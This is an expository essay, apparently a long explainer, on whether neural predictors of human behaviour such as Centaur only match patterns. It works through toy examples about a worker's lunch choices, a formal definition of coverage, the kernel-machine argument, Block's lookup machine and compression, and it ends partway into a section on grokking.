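# Does a Learned Predictive Model of Human Action Differ in Kind from Statistical Pattern Matching?

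## The question, and an example to test it on

A predictive model of human action takes a description of a situation and gives probabilities for what a person in that situation will do. The description may be a questionnaire with one answer missing, a half-played game, or a scene in an office kitchen. Here, *predictor* means any such system, whether a psychologist wrote its rules by hand or a computer program extracted them from records of past behaviour.

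Learned predictors of human behaviour are now built from large datasets. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur from the records of 60,092 people who made more than ten million choices in 160 psychology experiments. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) introduced Chiron, which they trained and tested on a total of 288,307 person records, some of them synthetic. Companies are also developing such predictors. In *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*, Dina (2026) reported that the startup Simile had reached a valuation of $2 billion and planned to build AI "twins" that companies could survey in place of real market research. But in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, Gupta (2026) described a study in which digital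 twins did not yet replicate the views of the individuals they represented.

A common objection to systems that predict human action is that they only match patterns, finding past cases that resemble the new one and repeating what happened then. The opposing view is that a network can develop a model of whatever produces its data, which for human action would mean a model of the person. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, report heated conversations on the general question in which it was unclear what people were arguing about.

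One problem is that "pattern" can be used so loosely that the objection is trivially true. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes general-purpose AI systems as software that learns patterns from large amounts of data, and the same chapter describes the internal representations these systems form. In that sense, everything a network learns is a pattern, including a model of a person. The objection is substantive only if pattern matching means something narrower, namely predicting a new case by substituting parts that behaved alike in past cases. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) defines this idea precisely.

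### How a predictor learns from records

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which combines numbers from the layer before it and passes on the result. The network's *parameters*, most of which are weights on the connections between units, stay fixed after training, whichever person the network is predicting. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes between input and output, and they change with each description it is given. Claims about what a network "represents" are mostly claims about activations.

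At the end of the computation the network has one score for each option. The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression* sets out the usual way of turning scores into probabilities: raise *e* to the power of each score and divide by the sum,

p(option j) = exp(score j) / Σ exp(score k).

Suppose Ana is about to open a blue fridge or a green one, and the network's scores are 2.0 for blue and 0.6 for green. Their exponentials are 7.39 and 1.82, which give probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20.

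Ana opens the blue fridge. The *negative log-likelihood*, the standard measure of error here, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what she did: −log 0.80, or 0.22. Had she opened the green one, the error would have been −log 0.20, or 1.61. Averaged over N choices,

error = −(1/N) Σ log p(choice made),

and lower is better. Hou (2026), in *S1CogBench*, a benchmark that tests small decision models on psychology experiments, gives the figures for blind guessing: 0.693 with two options and 1.386 with four. A predictor that gives probability zero to something a person then does has an infinite error, however well it did elsewhere. This happened to one of Hou's models, Laya. Its software rounds probabilities to four decimals, and that turned 192 of 108,248 human responses into impossibilities.

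Training adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. As an option's score increases, the error changes at a rate equal to the predicted probability minus the observation, which is 1 for the option the person took and 0 for any other. The network gave blue 0.80 and the person took blue, so the rate for blue is 0.80 − 1 = −0.20. The rate for green is 0.20 − 0 = +0.20. A training step therefore raises the blue score and lowers the green one, by passing the correction back through the layers to the weights that produced them. Training then moves on to the next record.

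If people in some situation choose blue 60% of the time, a predictor gets its lowest expected error on this measure, 0.673, by giving blue a probability of 0.6. Giving blue 0.9 would raise the expected error to 0.984. Training therefore pushes the predictor towards probabilities that match how often people make each choice, and some error remains wherever their choices vary.

The training procedure makes no reference to beliefs or reasons. Any way of computing the probabilities will do if it lowers the error, so we can't tell from the training method alone what sort of computation a trained network performs.

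Centaur is a full-scale example of the procedure. Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1, a language model that Meta had already trained on text. They froze its parameters, added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number, and trained only the additions. They counted the error only at the points where a person had made a choice, so learning to complete the experimenters' instructions did not reduce it. A person's earlier choices can also enter through the model's input, as in Hou's tests, where they change its activations but not its weights.

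A low error on the training records proves little, since a network with enough parameters can store them. When Binz and colleagues trained the model for more than one pass through the data, it began to overfit, fitting the training records at the expense of new ones. A better test uses records that the network never saw, and researchers must choose what to hold back.

Holding back people is the easier test, because Centaur had already been trained on data from hundreds or thousands of other people doing the same experiments. Binz and colleagues trained it on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. Centaur's error was 0.44, against 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. This means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 0.64 to the choice a new person made, and Llama about 0.56.

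Holding back situations makes for a harder test. The same team tested Centaur on a familiar task retold with magic carpets in place of spaceships, on a gambling task with three options where the closest training task had two, and on logical reasoning, a domain they had deliberately left out. Its error was lower than Llama's each time. Chiron's results suggest how much can depend on the choice of test. It predicted the answers of new individuals with an accuracy of 0.522 in domains it had trained on, and 0.391 in four domains that Ye and colleagues had excluded from prediction training. The questionnaires differ in difficulty, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop. A gap between the conditions of the training data and the conditions of use is called *distribution shift*.

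### Three readings of "differ in kind"

The claim that a learned predictor differs in kind from a pattern matcher may be about the predictor's internal computation. Two systems can give the same probabilities for the same descriptions even if one looks up the case and the other works out the situation described. Li and colleagues say the arguments are about how systems work, which is a separate matter from accuracy. Their example is a program that predicts the next position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences. The program is never wrong, but it would still be odd to say it has a model of the game.

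The claim may instead be about how well the model predicts after conditions change. A shopkeeper who wants to know how customers will react to a price the shop has never charged needs a predictor that is accurate at that price, and may not care at all how it works. Li and colleagues concede that the crucial question is often whether good performance will carry over to cases unlike those in the test. People probably conflate the two claims because they care about the computation in the hope of learning about the performance from it.

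Or the claim may be about understanding, either the predictor's or its users'. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes a move in psychology from explicit explanatory models to models built for prediction, which promise to generalise better but are harder to interpret. Research on models of the physical world has a similar split. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), some researchers use "world model" to mean a tool for understanding, which exposes the entities and mechanisms in a situation. Others use it to mean a tool for prediction, which they judge by how well it predicts the way the situation will develop.

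Two systems can differ in kind on one reading and not on another. The tic-tac-toe table and a program that keeps track of the board compute differently, but if the table lists every possible game, the program can't do better on any of them. A short table and a long one both work by lookup, but the long one still gives answers where the short one has no entry, so they differ in success under new conditions but not in type of computation.

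Understanding is different from having a world model and from predicting well. *Beyond World Models* (2025) argues from case studies that a system with a world model goes beyond surface correlations but still falls short of human-level understanding. A theory can also be valuable for its explanations even if it predicts worse than a black box. Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with models that psychologists had written by hand, including a version of prospect theory, a well-known account of how people weigh gains and losses. Centaur predicted better in all but one experiment, yet Binz and colleagues describe working out a unified theory of cognition from the model as the next step.

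### Ana and the two fridges

A small example makes the differences easier to see. Ana's office kitchen has a blue fridge and a green fridge. For 100 days she has put her lunch in the blue one in the morning and taken it out at noon. On day 101 a colleague tidies the kitchen at eleven. He may leave her lunch where it is or move it to the green fridge, and Ana may be in the kitchen watching or away at her desk. Nobody tells her what he did. Which fridge does she open first at noon?

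Consider four predictors, each of which knows everything that happened in the kitchen.

(a) The habit predictor counts what Ana did on past days and predicts more of the same.

(b) The tracker keeps a record of where the lunch is and predicts that she will go there.

(c) The belief model records where Ana *thinks* the lunch is and combines this with her wish to eat. The record changes only when she sees the lunch being moved. It is an *agent model*, a model whose variables stand for what someone believes and wants.

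(d) The last predictor applies the rule "she goes where she last saw it". This is a *behaviour rule*, which links observable circumstances directly to an action and has no variable for belief or desire.

| Case | (a) Habit | (b) Where the lunch is | (c) What Ana believes | (d) Where she last saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lunch stays in blue, Ana watches | Blue | Blue | Blue | Blue |
| 2. Lunch stays in blue, Ana is away | Blue | Blue | Blue | Blue |
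| 3. Lunch moves to green, Ana watches | Blue | Green | Green | Green |
| 4. Lunch moves to green, Ana is away | Blue | Green | Blue | Blue |

The four predictors make the same predictions in cases 1 and 2, and all of the first 100 days were like those cases. Training data from only those days would give no basis for choosing among them.

Case 3 separates the habit predictor from the others. Ana has watched her lunch go into the green fridge, and only the habit predictor still predicts that she will go to the blue one. An average score can hide this failure almost completely. Suppose every predictor gives a probability of 0.99 to the fridge it favours, so that a correct prediction has an error of 0.01 and a wrong one 4.61. If one noon in a hundred is like case 3 and the others are ordinary, the habit predictor's average error is 0.056, far below the 0.693 of guessing, even though it gets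 case 3 wrong every time.

Case 4 separates the tracker from the rest, because the tracker is right about the lunch but wrong about Ana, who has no way of knowing that the lunch moved. Knowing the right answer is different from knowing what a person will do, and a real system can do the first without the second. In a card-sorting task with four options, Hou found that a model named Nox made more correct choices than any other open model in the comparison, but predicted human players' choices worse than guessing would have (an error of 1.552 against 1.386).

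Psychologists have long used the structure of case 4 to study children. In a false-belief test, a child hears about a boy whose chocolate someone moves while he is out of the room, and has to say where the boy will look for it. But habit also gives the right answer in case 4, simply because Ana always goes to the blue fridge. Ruling out both habit and the tracker therefore requires cases 3 and 4 together.

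Even the pair can't distinguish (c) from (d), which agree in all four cases because seeing is the only way Ana learns anything in this story. This affects how to interpret test results. On two-option questions about false beliefs, four of the seven open models in Hou's benchmark scored between 81.8% and 82.8%, where guessing gives 50%. To the extent that the questions resemble case 4, a system with no variable for belief could get the same scores by following rule (d). Distinguishing (c) from (d) requires a situation in which Ana's belief comes from something other than seeing for herself, such as a message from the colleague.

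Whether cases 3 and 4 count as changed conditions depends on the predictor's training records. They are a distribution shift for a predictor trained only on Ana's 100 days. But they may be ordinary for one trained on the lunches of a million office workers, some of whom watched a colleague move their food and some of whom did not. In that case, we can infer less from a correct answer about how the predictor reached it.

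## What pattern matching is, and where it stops

People who call a network a pattern matcher can have quite different procedures in mind, and those procedures can disagree about the same new case. On days when Ana brings no lunch, she buys one in the canteen, which serves a different hot dish every day. Suppose these are all the records of what she ordered:

| Weather | Transport | Day | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
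| Rain | Bike | Monday | Soup |
| Snow | On foot | Monday | Soup |
| Rain | Bike | Tuesday | Curry |
| Snow | On foot | Tuesday | Curry |
| Rain | Bike | Wednesday | Pie |
| Sun | Bus | Wednesday | Salad |
| Hail | Scooter | Thursday | Chilli |

Today is Wednesday, it is snowing, and Ana came on foot. What will she order?

Exact lookup finds no match, because no record has this combination. Critics of language models often use "pattern matching" to mean something close to lookup. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), which compares reasoning in models and people, uses the term to mean using surface features to retrieve responses from training.

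A nearest-neighbour method finds the most similar records and repeats what happened in them. Two records share both the snow and the walk, so it predicts soup or curry, but the canteen serves neither on Wednesdays. A different measure of similarity might do better. *Generalization through Memorization* (2019) describes a language model with an added nearest-neighbour search that compares the network's activations for the new text with those for stored training text. Two passages with few words in common can therefore be neighbours if the network processes them alike.

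Counting is another candidate. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tried to describe a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with rules that count which word followed a given sequence in the training data. A rule may drop some words of the sequence or replace them with wildcards. In the canteen example, a rule that keeps "Wednesday" and replaces the other words with wildcards finds one pie and one salad, so it gives each a probability of 0.5. The best-fitting rule's top prediction matched the transformer's 79% of the time on simple children's stories and 68% on Wikipedia. But Nguyen chose the rule for each text after seeing the network's output, picking the one that came closest to it, and presents the result as a description rather than an explanation, so the percentages don't show that the network itself counts sequences.

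Regression fits a formula to the records. A straight line through a shop's sales at €4 and €5 also predicts sales at €9, a price the shop has never charged. That prediction depends on the assumption that the line continues to €9.

The broadest usage of "pattern matching" covers nearly everything. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) include patterns that range from single words to abstract sentence templates. They replaced most of the content words in a passage with nonsense strings and asked language models to translate it. Given enough context, models turned "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair", where the original had "a second chair". No database holds that sentence, so the models can't have looked it up. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas still call the process pattern matching, and regard it as a key ingredient of intelligence.

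### Substitution, exactly defined

In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues define pattern matching narrowly enough to test. In the canteen example, "rain, bike" and "snow, on foot" led to matching orders on both Monday and Tuesday, and the records show no difference between them. The rainy ride led to pie on Wednesday, so one can predict pie for the snowy walk that day too.

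The formal version starts from a function f that gives one output for every input sequence of a fixed length, and a set D of training inputs. Pick some of the positions in the sequence, and two fragments, a and a′, that could fill them. A *co-occurrence* is a pair of inputs in D, one containing a and the other a′, that are identical everywhere else. The two fragments are *functionally k-equivalent* if

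1. D contains at least k different co-occurrences of them, and
2. in every co-occurrence, f gives the same output for both inputs.

The number k is the minimum number of co-occurrences a substitution needs. The rainy ride and the snowy walk have two, Monday and Tuesday, so they are equivalent for k = 1 and k = 2 but not for k = 3. "Rain, bike" and "sun, bus" share Wednesday, but Ana ordered different things, so they are not equivalent for any k.

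The *substitution graph* has a point for every possible input, recorded or not, and an edge between two points whenever swapping equivalent fragments turns one into the other. The *k-coverage* of the data is the set of all inputs connected to a training input by some path in the graph. Paths can have several steps, so if A is equivalent to B and B to C, Wednesday's order can pass from A to C even if A and C never shared a day.

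The records don't cover a hailstorm and a scooter on a Wednesday. The only record of "hail, scooter" is from a Thursday, and there is no other Thursday to compare it with. A person reading the table would probably still guess pie, reasoning that hail leaves a scooter rider cold and wet and that Ana orders hot food then. That reasoning uses knowledge from outside the seven records.

*The Coverage Principle* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, states the general principle that a learner relying on pattern matching can generalise reliably only to inputs within coverage. The boundary depends on the data and on k, not on the network's design, so researchers can compute coverage before running a test. Chang and colleagues complain that earlier researchers usually diagnosed pattern matching after the fact, without defining it.

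The definition doesn't always match everyday usage. The regression line's figure for €9 lies outside coverage, because no record contains that price and no substitution can produce one that does. Yet many people would still call a fitted line a statistical pattern.

### What networks did with random tasks

To study substitution alone, Chang and colleagues needed tasks that offered no other route to the right answer. They took 50 symbols and filled in two tables at random. One table, f₁, gives a symbol for every pair of symbols. The other, f₂, takes that result together with a third symbol and gives the final answer:

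answer = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃).

In the canteen, f₁ would turn the weather and the transport into "cold and wet" or "warm and dry", and f₂ would turn that state and the day into a dish. The network is given the three symbols and the answer, but never the state in between. Because the tables are random, arithmetic and common sense can't help.

They drew training examples from combinations of 70% of the entries in each table, then trained a 96-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an older transformer design, from scratch. One test set contained 2,000 new combinations of those entries, and another contained 2,000 inputs that each needed at least one entry missing from training.

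With 5,000 training examples, every input in the first test set was already within coverage at k = 1, but the network did not get them all right because it needed more than one shared context. When it was trained on 10,000 examples, its accuracy rose with the number of shared contexts that supported the substitution, and weakly supported cases stayed less accurate even after very long training. This seems sensible, because a single agreement may be a coincidence. In a random table with 50 symbols, two unrelated fragments agree in one given context 1 time in 50, and in two given contexts 1 time in 2,500.

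Outside coverage, accuracy stayed at about 1 in 50, the rate of blind guessing, no matter how long training lasted. Little follows from this figure, because the missing entries are random and no learner could infer them from the rest of the table. Chang and colleagues use these inputs as a control, which confirms that substitution is the only way to succeed at the task.

The results on data and network size are more informative. Chang and colleagues proved that a learner confined to k-coverage needs a number of examples that grows roughly as

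n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

to get every new combination right, where n is the number of symbols. The exponent is 2.25 for k = 2 and approaches 2.5 as k increases. GPT-2's measured exponent was 2.26, which means that doubling the number of symbols takes nearly five times as many examples. Making the network about twenty times larger hardly changed this: the exponents were 2.13, 2.26 and 2.28 for networks of 68 million, 96 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Mamba, a network with a different design that carries a running summary along the sequence, also fell within the predicted range, although unstable training limited that test to 100 symbols. So the larger networks followed the same law, and their extra parameters did not make up for missing data.

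### When one fact works in two ways

Substitution has a weakness even when every step is familiar. Suppose that cycling makes Ana hungry, and that hunger also affects her order. The rainy ride and the snowy walk still leave her equally cold and wet, but they are no longer interchangeable, because the ride also makes her hungry. Only fragments with the same transport can now replace each other, so fewer records support each substitution. Chang and colleagues use the term *path ambiguity* for cases like this, where one input affects the output by two routes.

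They built a random task of this kind, in which x₂ feeds into both tables. Even when trained on 50,000 of the about 61,000 possible combinations of the available entries, GPT-2 failed to reach full accuracy on new combinations. The 1.5-billion-parameter version did no better, and Mamba failed in a similar way. One network reached 96% after 36,000 passes through the data, but it had formed a separate internal code for each combination of the hidden state and x₂, when one code for each state would have been enough.

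Training the networks to write out the hidden state before the answer, a form of *chain of thought*, helped only partly. It lowered the data exponent from 2.58 to 1.76 on a three-step task. On the path-ambiguity task it improved accuracy, but the networks still made errors under conditions that gave perfect scores on the simpler task.

This matters for predicting people, because a single event often changes both what someone believes and what they want. When a meeting overruns, Ana realizes that the canteen may have sold out of pie, and she also gets hungrier. If the results from the random tasks carry over to cases like this, a predictor that relies on substitution would need a lot of data to separate the two effects, and might never represent either of them on its own.

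### A hidden state inside the matcher

Chang and colleagues also examined the activations of the networks that had succeeded on the simpler task. Pairs of symbols that led to the same hidden state had more similar activations than pairs that led to different states. These activations clustered more tightly when more shared contexts supported substituting one pair for the other, and they didn't cluster at all outside coverage.

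Clusters could be a by-product that plays no part in the answer, so the team tested them with an *activation edit*, a change to a network's activations that shows whether its output changes as predicted. They ran the network on one input, then on another whose first two symbols led to a different hidden state. Next they copied the activations at one place in the network from the second run into the first, and measured

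effect = (p_edited − p_original) / (p_other − p_original),

where each p is the probability of the second input's answer: in the edited run, the original run and the other run. An effect near 1 means that the edit alone switches the network almost completely to the other answer. The clusters turned out to play a causal role in the predictions.

A network trained on a large set of canteen records might likewise develop an internal state for "cold and wet", which no record mentions. Researchers could find this state and edit it, changing Ana's predicted order from salad to pie. On this definition, the network would still be matching patterns, because it does its matching through the hidden state, which gives interchangeable fragments the same internal code. An internal representation that affects the output is not enough to refute the claim that a network matches patterns. Whether it is enough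 for an internal model depends on the criteria for having one.

The same finding is a problem for anyone who uses "pattern matching" to mean something shallow. These networks were never shown the intermediate step, but they learned a code for it from the answers alone. Researchers could easily miss such a code because the clusters did not always line up with the network's codes for the symbols themselves. A common method that translates activations directly into vocabulary may therefore fail to detect them.

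### Right answers outside coverage

A network that is reliably right about inputs outside coverage must be doing something other than substitution. Chang and colleagues name two possibilities. *Property-based generalisation* uses a fact about a whole function, such as that the order of its inputs doesn't matter. *Shared-operator generalisation* reuses one computation at different points in a task.

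Clock arithmetic is a clean example of success beyond the boundary. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2 and 10 + 5 = 3. Adding the same number to two different numbers always gives two different results, so no two numbers are functionally equivalent. The substitution graph therefore has no connections, and coverage includes only the training sums. Yet neural networks can learn to do sums that were not in their training data. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that they place the numbers on a circle and turn addition into rotation, sometimes long after they have memorised the training examples. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same delay in an image generator. The generator's accuracy on new sums stayed near chance for a long time, until it began combining periodic features according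 to the trigonometric rules for adding angles. By the exact definition, then, neural networks can do more than match patterns. But these are tiny tasks governed by a perfectly regular rule, and human behaviour may not follow any rule that regular.

Reusing a computation is harder for an ordinary transformer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained one on 40,000 invented facts, each linking one of 2,000 invented entities to another. Every fact appeared on its own in training, but only 95% also appeared in chains of two. The trained network could complete a new chain if the second fact was among those 95%. Otherwise its accuracy stayed near chance, even though it had learned both facts separately. The lower layers still correctly identified the entity in the middle of the chain. But the remaining 5% of facts had appeared only as single questions, which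 the lower layers answered, so the upper layers had learned only to pass those answers on.

Zhang and colleagues then changed the design so that the information passed through the same layers twice, which made everything the network had learned about single facts available at both steps. Accuracy rose to 0.97 on chains where only the second fact was new to chaining, and to 0.84 where both facts were. With a more modern transformer design, the figures were 0.83 and 0.54. *DiscoLoop* (2026) also found that looped networks of this type combine two steps, but far from perfectly outside the training distribution.

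The definition of coverage requires inputs of one length, so it doesn't strictly apply to a mixture of single facts and chains. If we count only the chains, substitution can't reach a new chain when either of its facts hasn't appeared in a chain before. The ordinary network still made clear progress when this was true of only the first fact, and the looped network could also complete most of the chains when it was true of the second. A network's ability to get beyond coverage, which is set by the data alone, evidently depends on how the network is built.

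### From random tables to people

Chang and colleagues studied only short artificial tasks and left natural data for later work. Their definition is hard to apply to human action for three reasons.

Descriptions of human situations are long and rarely match word for word, but a co-occurrence requires two records that are identical except for one fragment. Such pairs must be scarce in the text that a predictor like Centaur learned from. Nobody has mapped Centaur's coverage boundary, so we can't tell whether a correct prediction about a new experiment lies outside it or follows from substitutions in that text.

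It is also hard to know in advance which fragments are interchangeable. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios. In one, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. People answered correctly 79% of the time, but fewer than 1% answered correctly when the coffee was replaced with stew. The physics is the same in both cases, but a model that treated them as interchangeable would predict people's answers badly. Carelessness alone doesn't explain such errors. When another 70 people answered some questions twice, their accuracy on the two occasions correlated at 0.60.

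The most accurate language models in the study got more answers right than the participants did but resembled them less. Studdiford and Lupyan took a smaller model whose answers matched people's best and switched off the components most sensitive to specific content, such as the kind of object in the scenario. This reduced the match more than switching off the components sensitive to abstract structure. They conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching, by which they mean responding to a problem's full content instead of its abstract form. Chang and colleagues use the term in nearly the opposite way. Treating coffee and stew alike would count as abstraction for Studdiford and Lupyan, but Chang and colleagues would call it pattern matching if the system had learned from shared contexts that the two are interchangeable.

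The most serious obstacle is noise. The definition requires the same output in every co-occurrence, but people in the same situation don't always do the same thing. Suppose that after either a rainy ride or a snowy walk, Ana orders the hot dish with probability 0.8 and the salad otherwise. The two situations are equivalent, but an order from one will match an order from the other only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The chance that they match on all of five shared days is 0.15, and on all of twenty it is below 1 in 2,000. In the random tasks, more shared contexts strengthened the case for a substitution, but here they would almost certainly produce a mismatch that rules it out.

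An obvious fix is to compare probabilities instead of single actions. Nguyen measures the difference between two predictions as half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, which would work here too. If Ana orders the hot dish 80% of the time after a rainy ride and 74% after a snowy walk, the distance is 0.06. We could treat two fragments as equivalent whenever the distance stays below some tolerance in all the contexts they share. This takes many records of each combination, because one lunch isn't enough to estimate a probability. The errors can also add up along a path. With a tolerance of 0.05, a prediction that depends on four substitutions could be off by as much as 0.20. Coverage would then have no sharp boundary, because its extent would depend on how much error we accept.

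## Whether the difference is only one of degree

Noise blurs the boundary of coverage, but a more radical view is that there is no boundary at all, and that predictors differ only in how elaborate their pattern matching is. The argument for this view has three steps:

1. Training fits a network's parameters to past data.
2. Parameters fitted in this way encode only regularities of those data.
3. So whatever the network does is pattern matching, however elaborate.

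Step 1 is plainly true of any network that learns from records. The dispute is over what follows from it.

### From training to computation

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, reject the common claim that a language model is "just a next-word predictor" because its developers trained it to predict the next word. By the same reasoning, they argue, one could call it just a number cruncher that has nothing to do with words, because a network adds and multiplies numbers. Hardly anyone says this, and Grzankowski et al. see no better reason to stop at "next-word predictor". They compare a model trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. Both predict the next word, so that description can't explain why only the baking model can help someone whisk an egg.

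They also argue that a thing's function can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy once children played with it and the manufacturer started improving it for play. By this standard, Centaur's function is to predict human choices, even though it began as a model of text. But that doesn't settle how Centaur works, because it could have this function whether it predicts by lookup or by some other method.

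In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a system lacks an ability because its workings can be described in simpler terms. A piano is a collection of hammers striking strings, but it doesn't follow that a piano can't produce harmony. Likewise, the claim that a network "only does statistics" counts against its having an ability only if there is evidence that statistics can't produce that ability. Their default hypothesis is still that the network is looking up memorised answers, and they require evidence to reject it. They note that networks can memorise millions of examples with random labels, where there is no principle to learn.

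### A mathematical version of the argument

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, gives the argument a more exact form. Gradient descent is the name for training by small corrections to the parameters. A step that corrects the prediction for Ana's rainy bike ride also changes the prediction for her snowy walk, perhaps by a lot, and the prediction for a sunny bus trip, perhaps hardly at all. Domingos added up these side effects over the whole of training. He proved that, as the steps become very small, the final prediction for a new case x is

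prediction(x) = b + Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ),

where the sum runs over the training examples xᵢ. K measures how similarly the outputs for x and xᵢ responded to changes in the parameters during training. The weight aᵢ depends on the errors on that example, and b is the prediction before training. A method that predicts from a weighted sum of similarities is called a *kernel machine*. Domingos concludes that deep networks in effect match each new case against stored examples, and he doubts that they discover new representations of the data.

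*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) points out that the similarity in this formula depends on how the model responds to the two cases, not on how close together they are as inputs. In Domingos's own example, a sine wave, all the peaks count as close together however far apart they lie. The formula's weights also change with the new case, unlike those in an ordinary kernel machine.

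A bigger problem is that the theorem applies to any model with smoothly adjustable parameters, including a physicist's formula. Suppose we know that a stone falls ½gt² metres in t seconds, and use gradient descent to estimate g from drops that all lasted less than a second. The formula then predicts a fall of 44 metres in three seconds, which is right if we ignore air resistance. By Domingos's theorem, this prediction is a similarity-weighted sum over the short drops, but it is also an application of a law of motion. A model can therefore be a kernel machine and still have learned a general law.

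In *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022), Courtois, Morel and Arias tested networks on tasks of increasing difficulty. The networks solved the simplest tasks perfectly, but on a harder one, recovering a shape from its boundary, they failed on examples too different from the training examples. Courtois and colleagues attribute the failure to the theorem, but the theorem also applies to the easy tasks, so it can't by itself explain why the networks fail on only some tasks.

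### Past cases and the regularities in them

People, like networks, rely on past data. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume observed that we expect bread to nourish us because it has done so before, and that we can't justify this expectation from experience without assuming that the future will resemble the past. Hume thought we predict people the same way. A prisoner gives up hope of escape because he expects neither the jailer nor the walls to give way, and both expectations come from experience. If the colleague who moved Ana's lunch predicts that she will look in the blue fridge because she thinks her lunch is there, he too is drawing on what he has seen people do before.

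One could accept that human forecasting is pattern matching too, but then the argument is no longer an objection to networks in particular. One could instead distinguish the evidence for a prediction from its content. Our evidence for the law of falling bodies is a finite number of observations, but the law also covers drops that nobody has made.

Step 2 therefore depends on what counts as a regularity of the data. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its general-purpose models had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. The result could not have been in the training data because nobody had found it, although Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reported that the mathematical tools were already known. If "regularities" means stored passages and their close variants, the result shows that step 2 is false. The result does not refute step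 2 if "regularities" also includes the principles by which mathematicians construct proofs. But the term would then also include the principle that people act on their beliefs, and a network that had learned this principle would still count as a pattern matcher. The conclusion would be true only in the loose sense in which everything a network learns is a pattern. In the exact sense, it is false for networks that have learned clock arithmetic, where the new sums lie outside coverage.

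### From a table to a rule

None of this rules out a continuous scale from lookup to something better. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes the extreme case of lookup. Programmers give a machine a list of every conversation two people could type in an hour in which one party's replies make sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the person answers, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

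Block describes a machine that could talk sensibly about anything for an hour, but he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers had thought of every reply. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

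Nobody could build a machine that stores a list of every sensible conversation. Suppose an hour's conversation has 1,000 words, and only two words would make sense at each point. There would still be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ conversations, or about 10³⁰¹, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real system that could converse this well on any subject would have to use something much shorter than the list.

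A rule for predicting what someone will do can be much shorter than a list of every case. Suppose we want to predict whether Ana will order the hot dish at lunch from 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether it is raining and whether she cycled. A table with a row for every combination needs 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rows. A rule that starts from a constant and adds a weight for each feature present needs only 21 numbers.

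This rule can't express that cycling in the rain affects Ana's order by more than the sum of their separate effects. To include this, we can give that pair of features its own weight. There are 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible triples.

| What has its own weight | Numbers to store, including the constant |
|---|---|
| Single features | 21 |
| Single features and pairs | 211 |
| Single features, pairs and triples | 1,351 |
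| Combinations of every size | 1,048,576 |

The last rule has as many weights as the table has rows, and it can reproduce any table exactly. We can therefore get from the short rule to full lookup by adding one weight at a time, and no particular weight marks the boundary between them. The short rule and the full table still behave very differently. After a thousand lunches, more than 99.9% of the table's rows are still blank, while the short rule gives a prediction for every row, right or wrong.

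### What compression shows

*Minimum description length* is a principle for choosing a point on this scale. Imagine sending a list of Ana's orders to someone who already has the 20 features for each day. We can send a rule first and then whatever else the recipient needs to reconstruct the orders. The principle prefers the rule with the smallest

total length = length of the rule + length of the data given the rule.

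If a rule gives probability p to what Ana did, an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits to record it. This is the negative log-likelihood, measured in bits.

Without a rule, 10,000 yes-or-no orders take 10,000 bits to record. If the rule with 21 numbers always gives its favoured option a probability of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, each order takes 0.72 bits on average. At 16 bits per number, the rule takes another 336 bits, for a total of about 7,555. Adding all the pairs lengthens the rule to 3,376 bits, which is worthwhile only if it raises the accuracy to about 92%. With 100,000 orders, about 82% would be enough, so more data can justify a more complicated rule.

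If a short rule shortens a long list of orders this much, the orders must have some regularity, and the rule must have captured at least part of it. A stored list of the answers doesn't shorten anything, since it is as long as the answers themselves.

But compression doesn't show what the regularity is about. For Ana's first 100 days, the habit predictor's rule is a shorter description than any rule about her beliefs. A rule about her beliefs justifies its extra length only if the records include enough days on which it predicts better than the habit rule.

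We also can't measure the length of what a network has learned by counting its parameters, because a large network can compute a simple function. During training, a network can even switch from memorising answers to using a compact rule, with no change in the number of parameters.

### A break within one network

This change is known as *grokking*. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, after training small transformers on several algorithmic tasks. The networks reached perfect accuracy on their training examples, and much later their accuracy on new examples often rose sharply.

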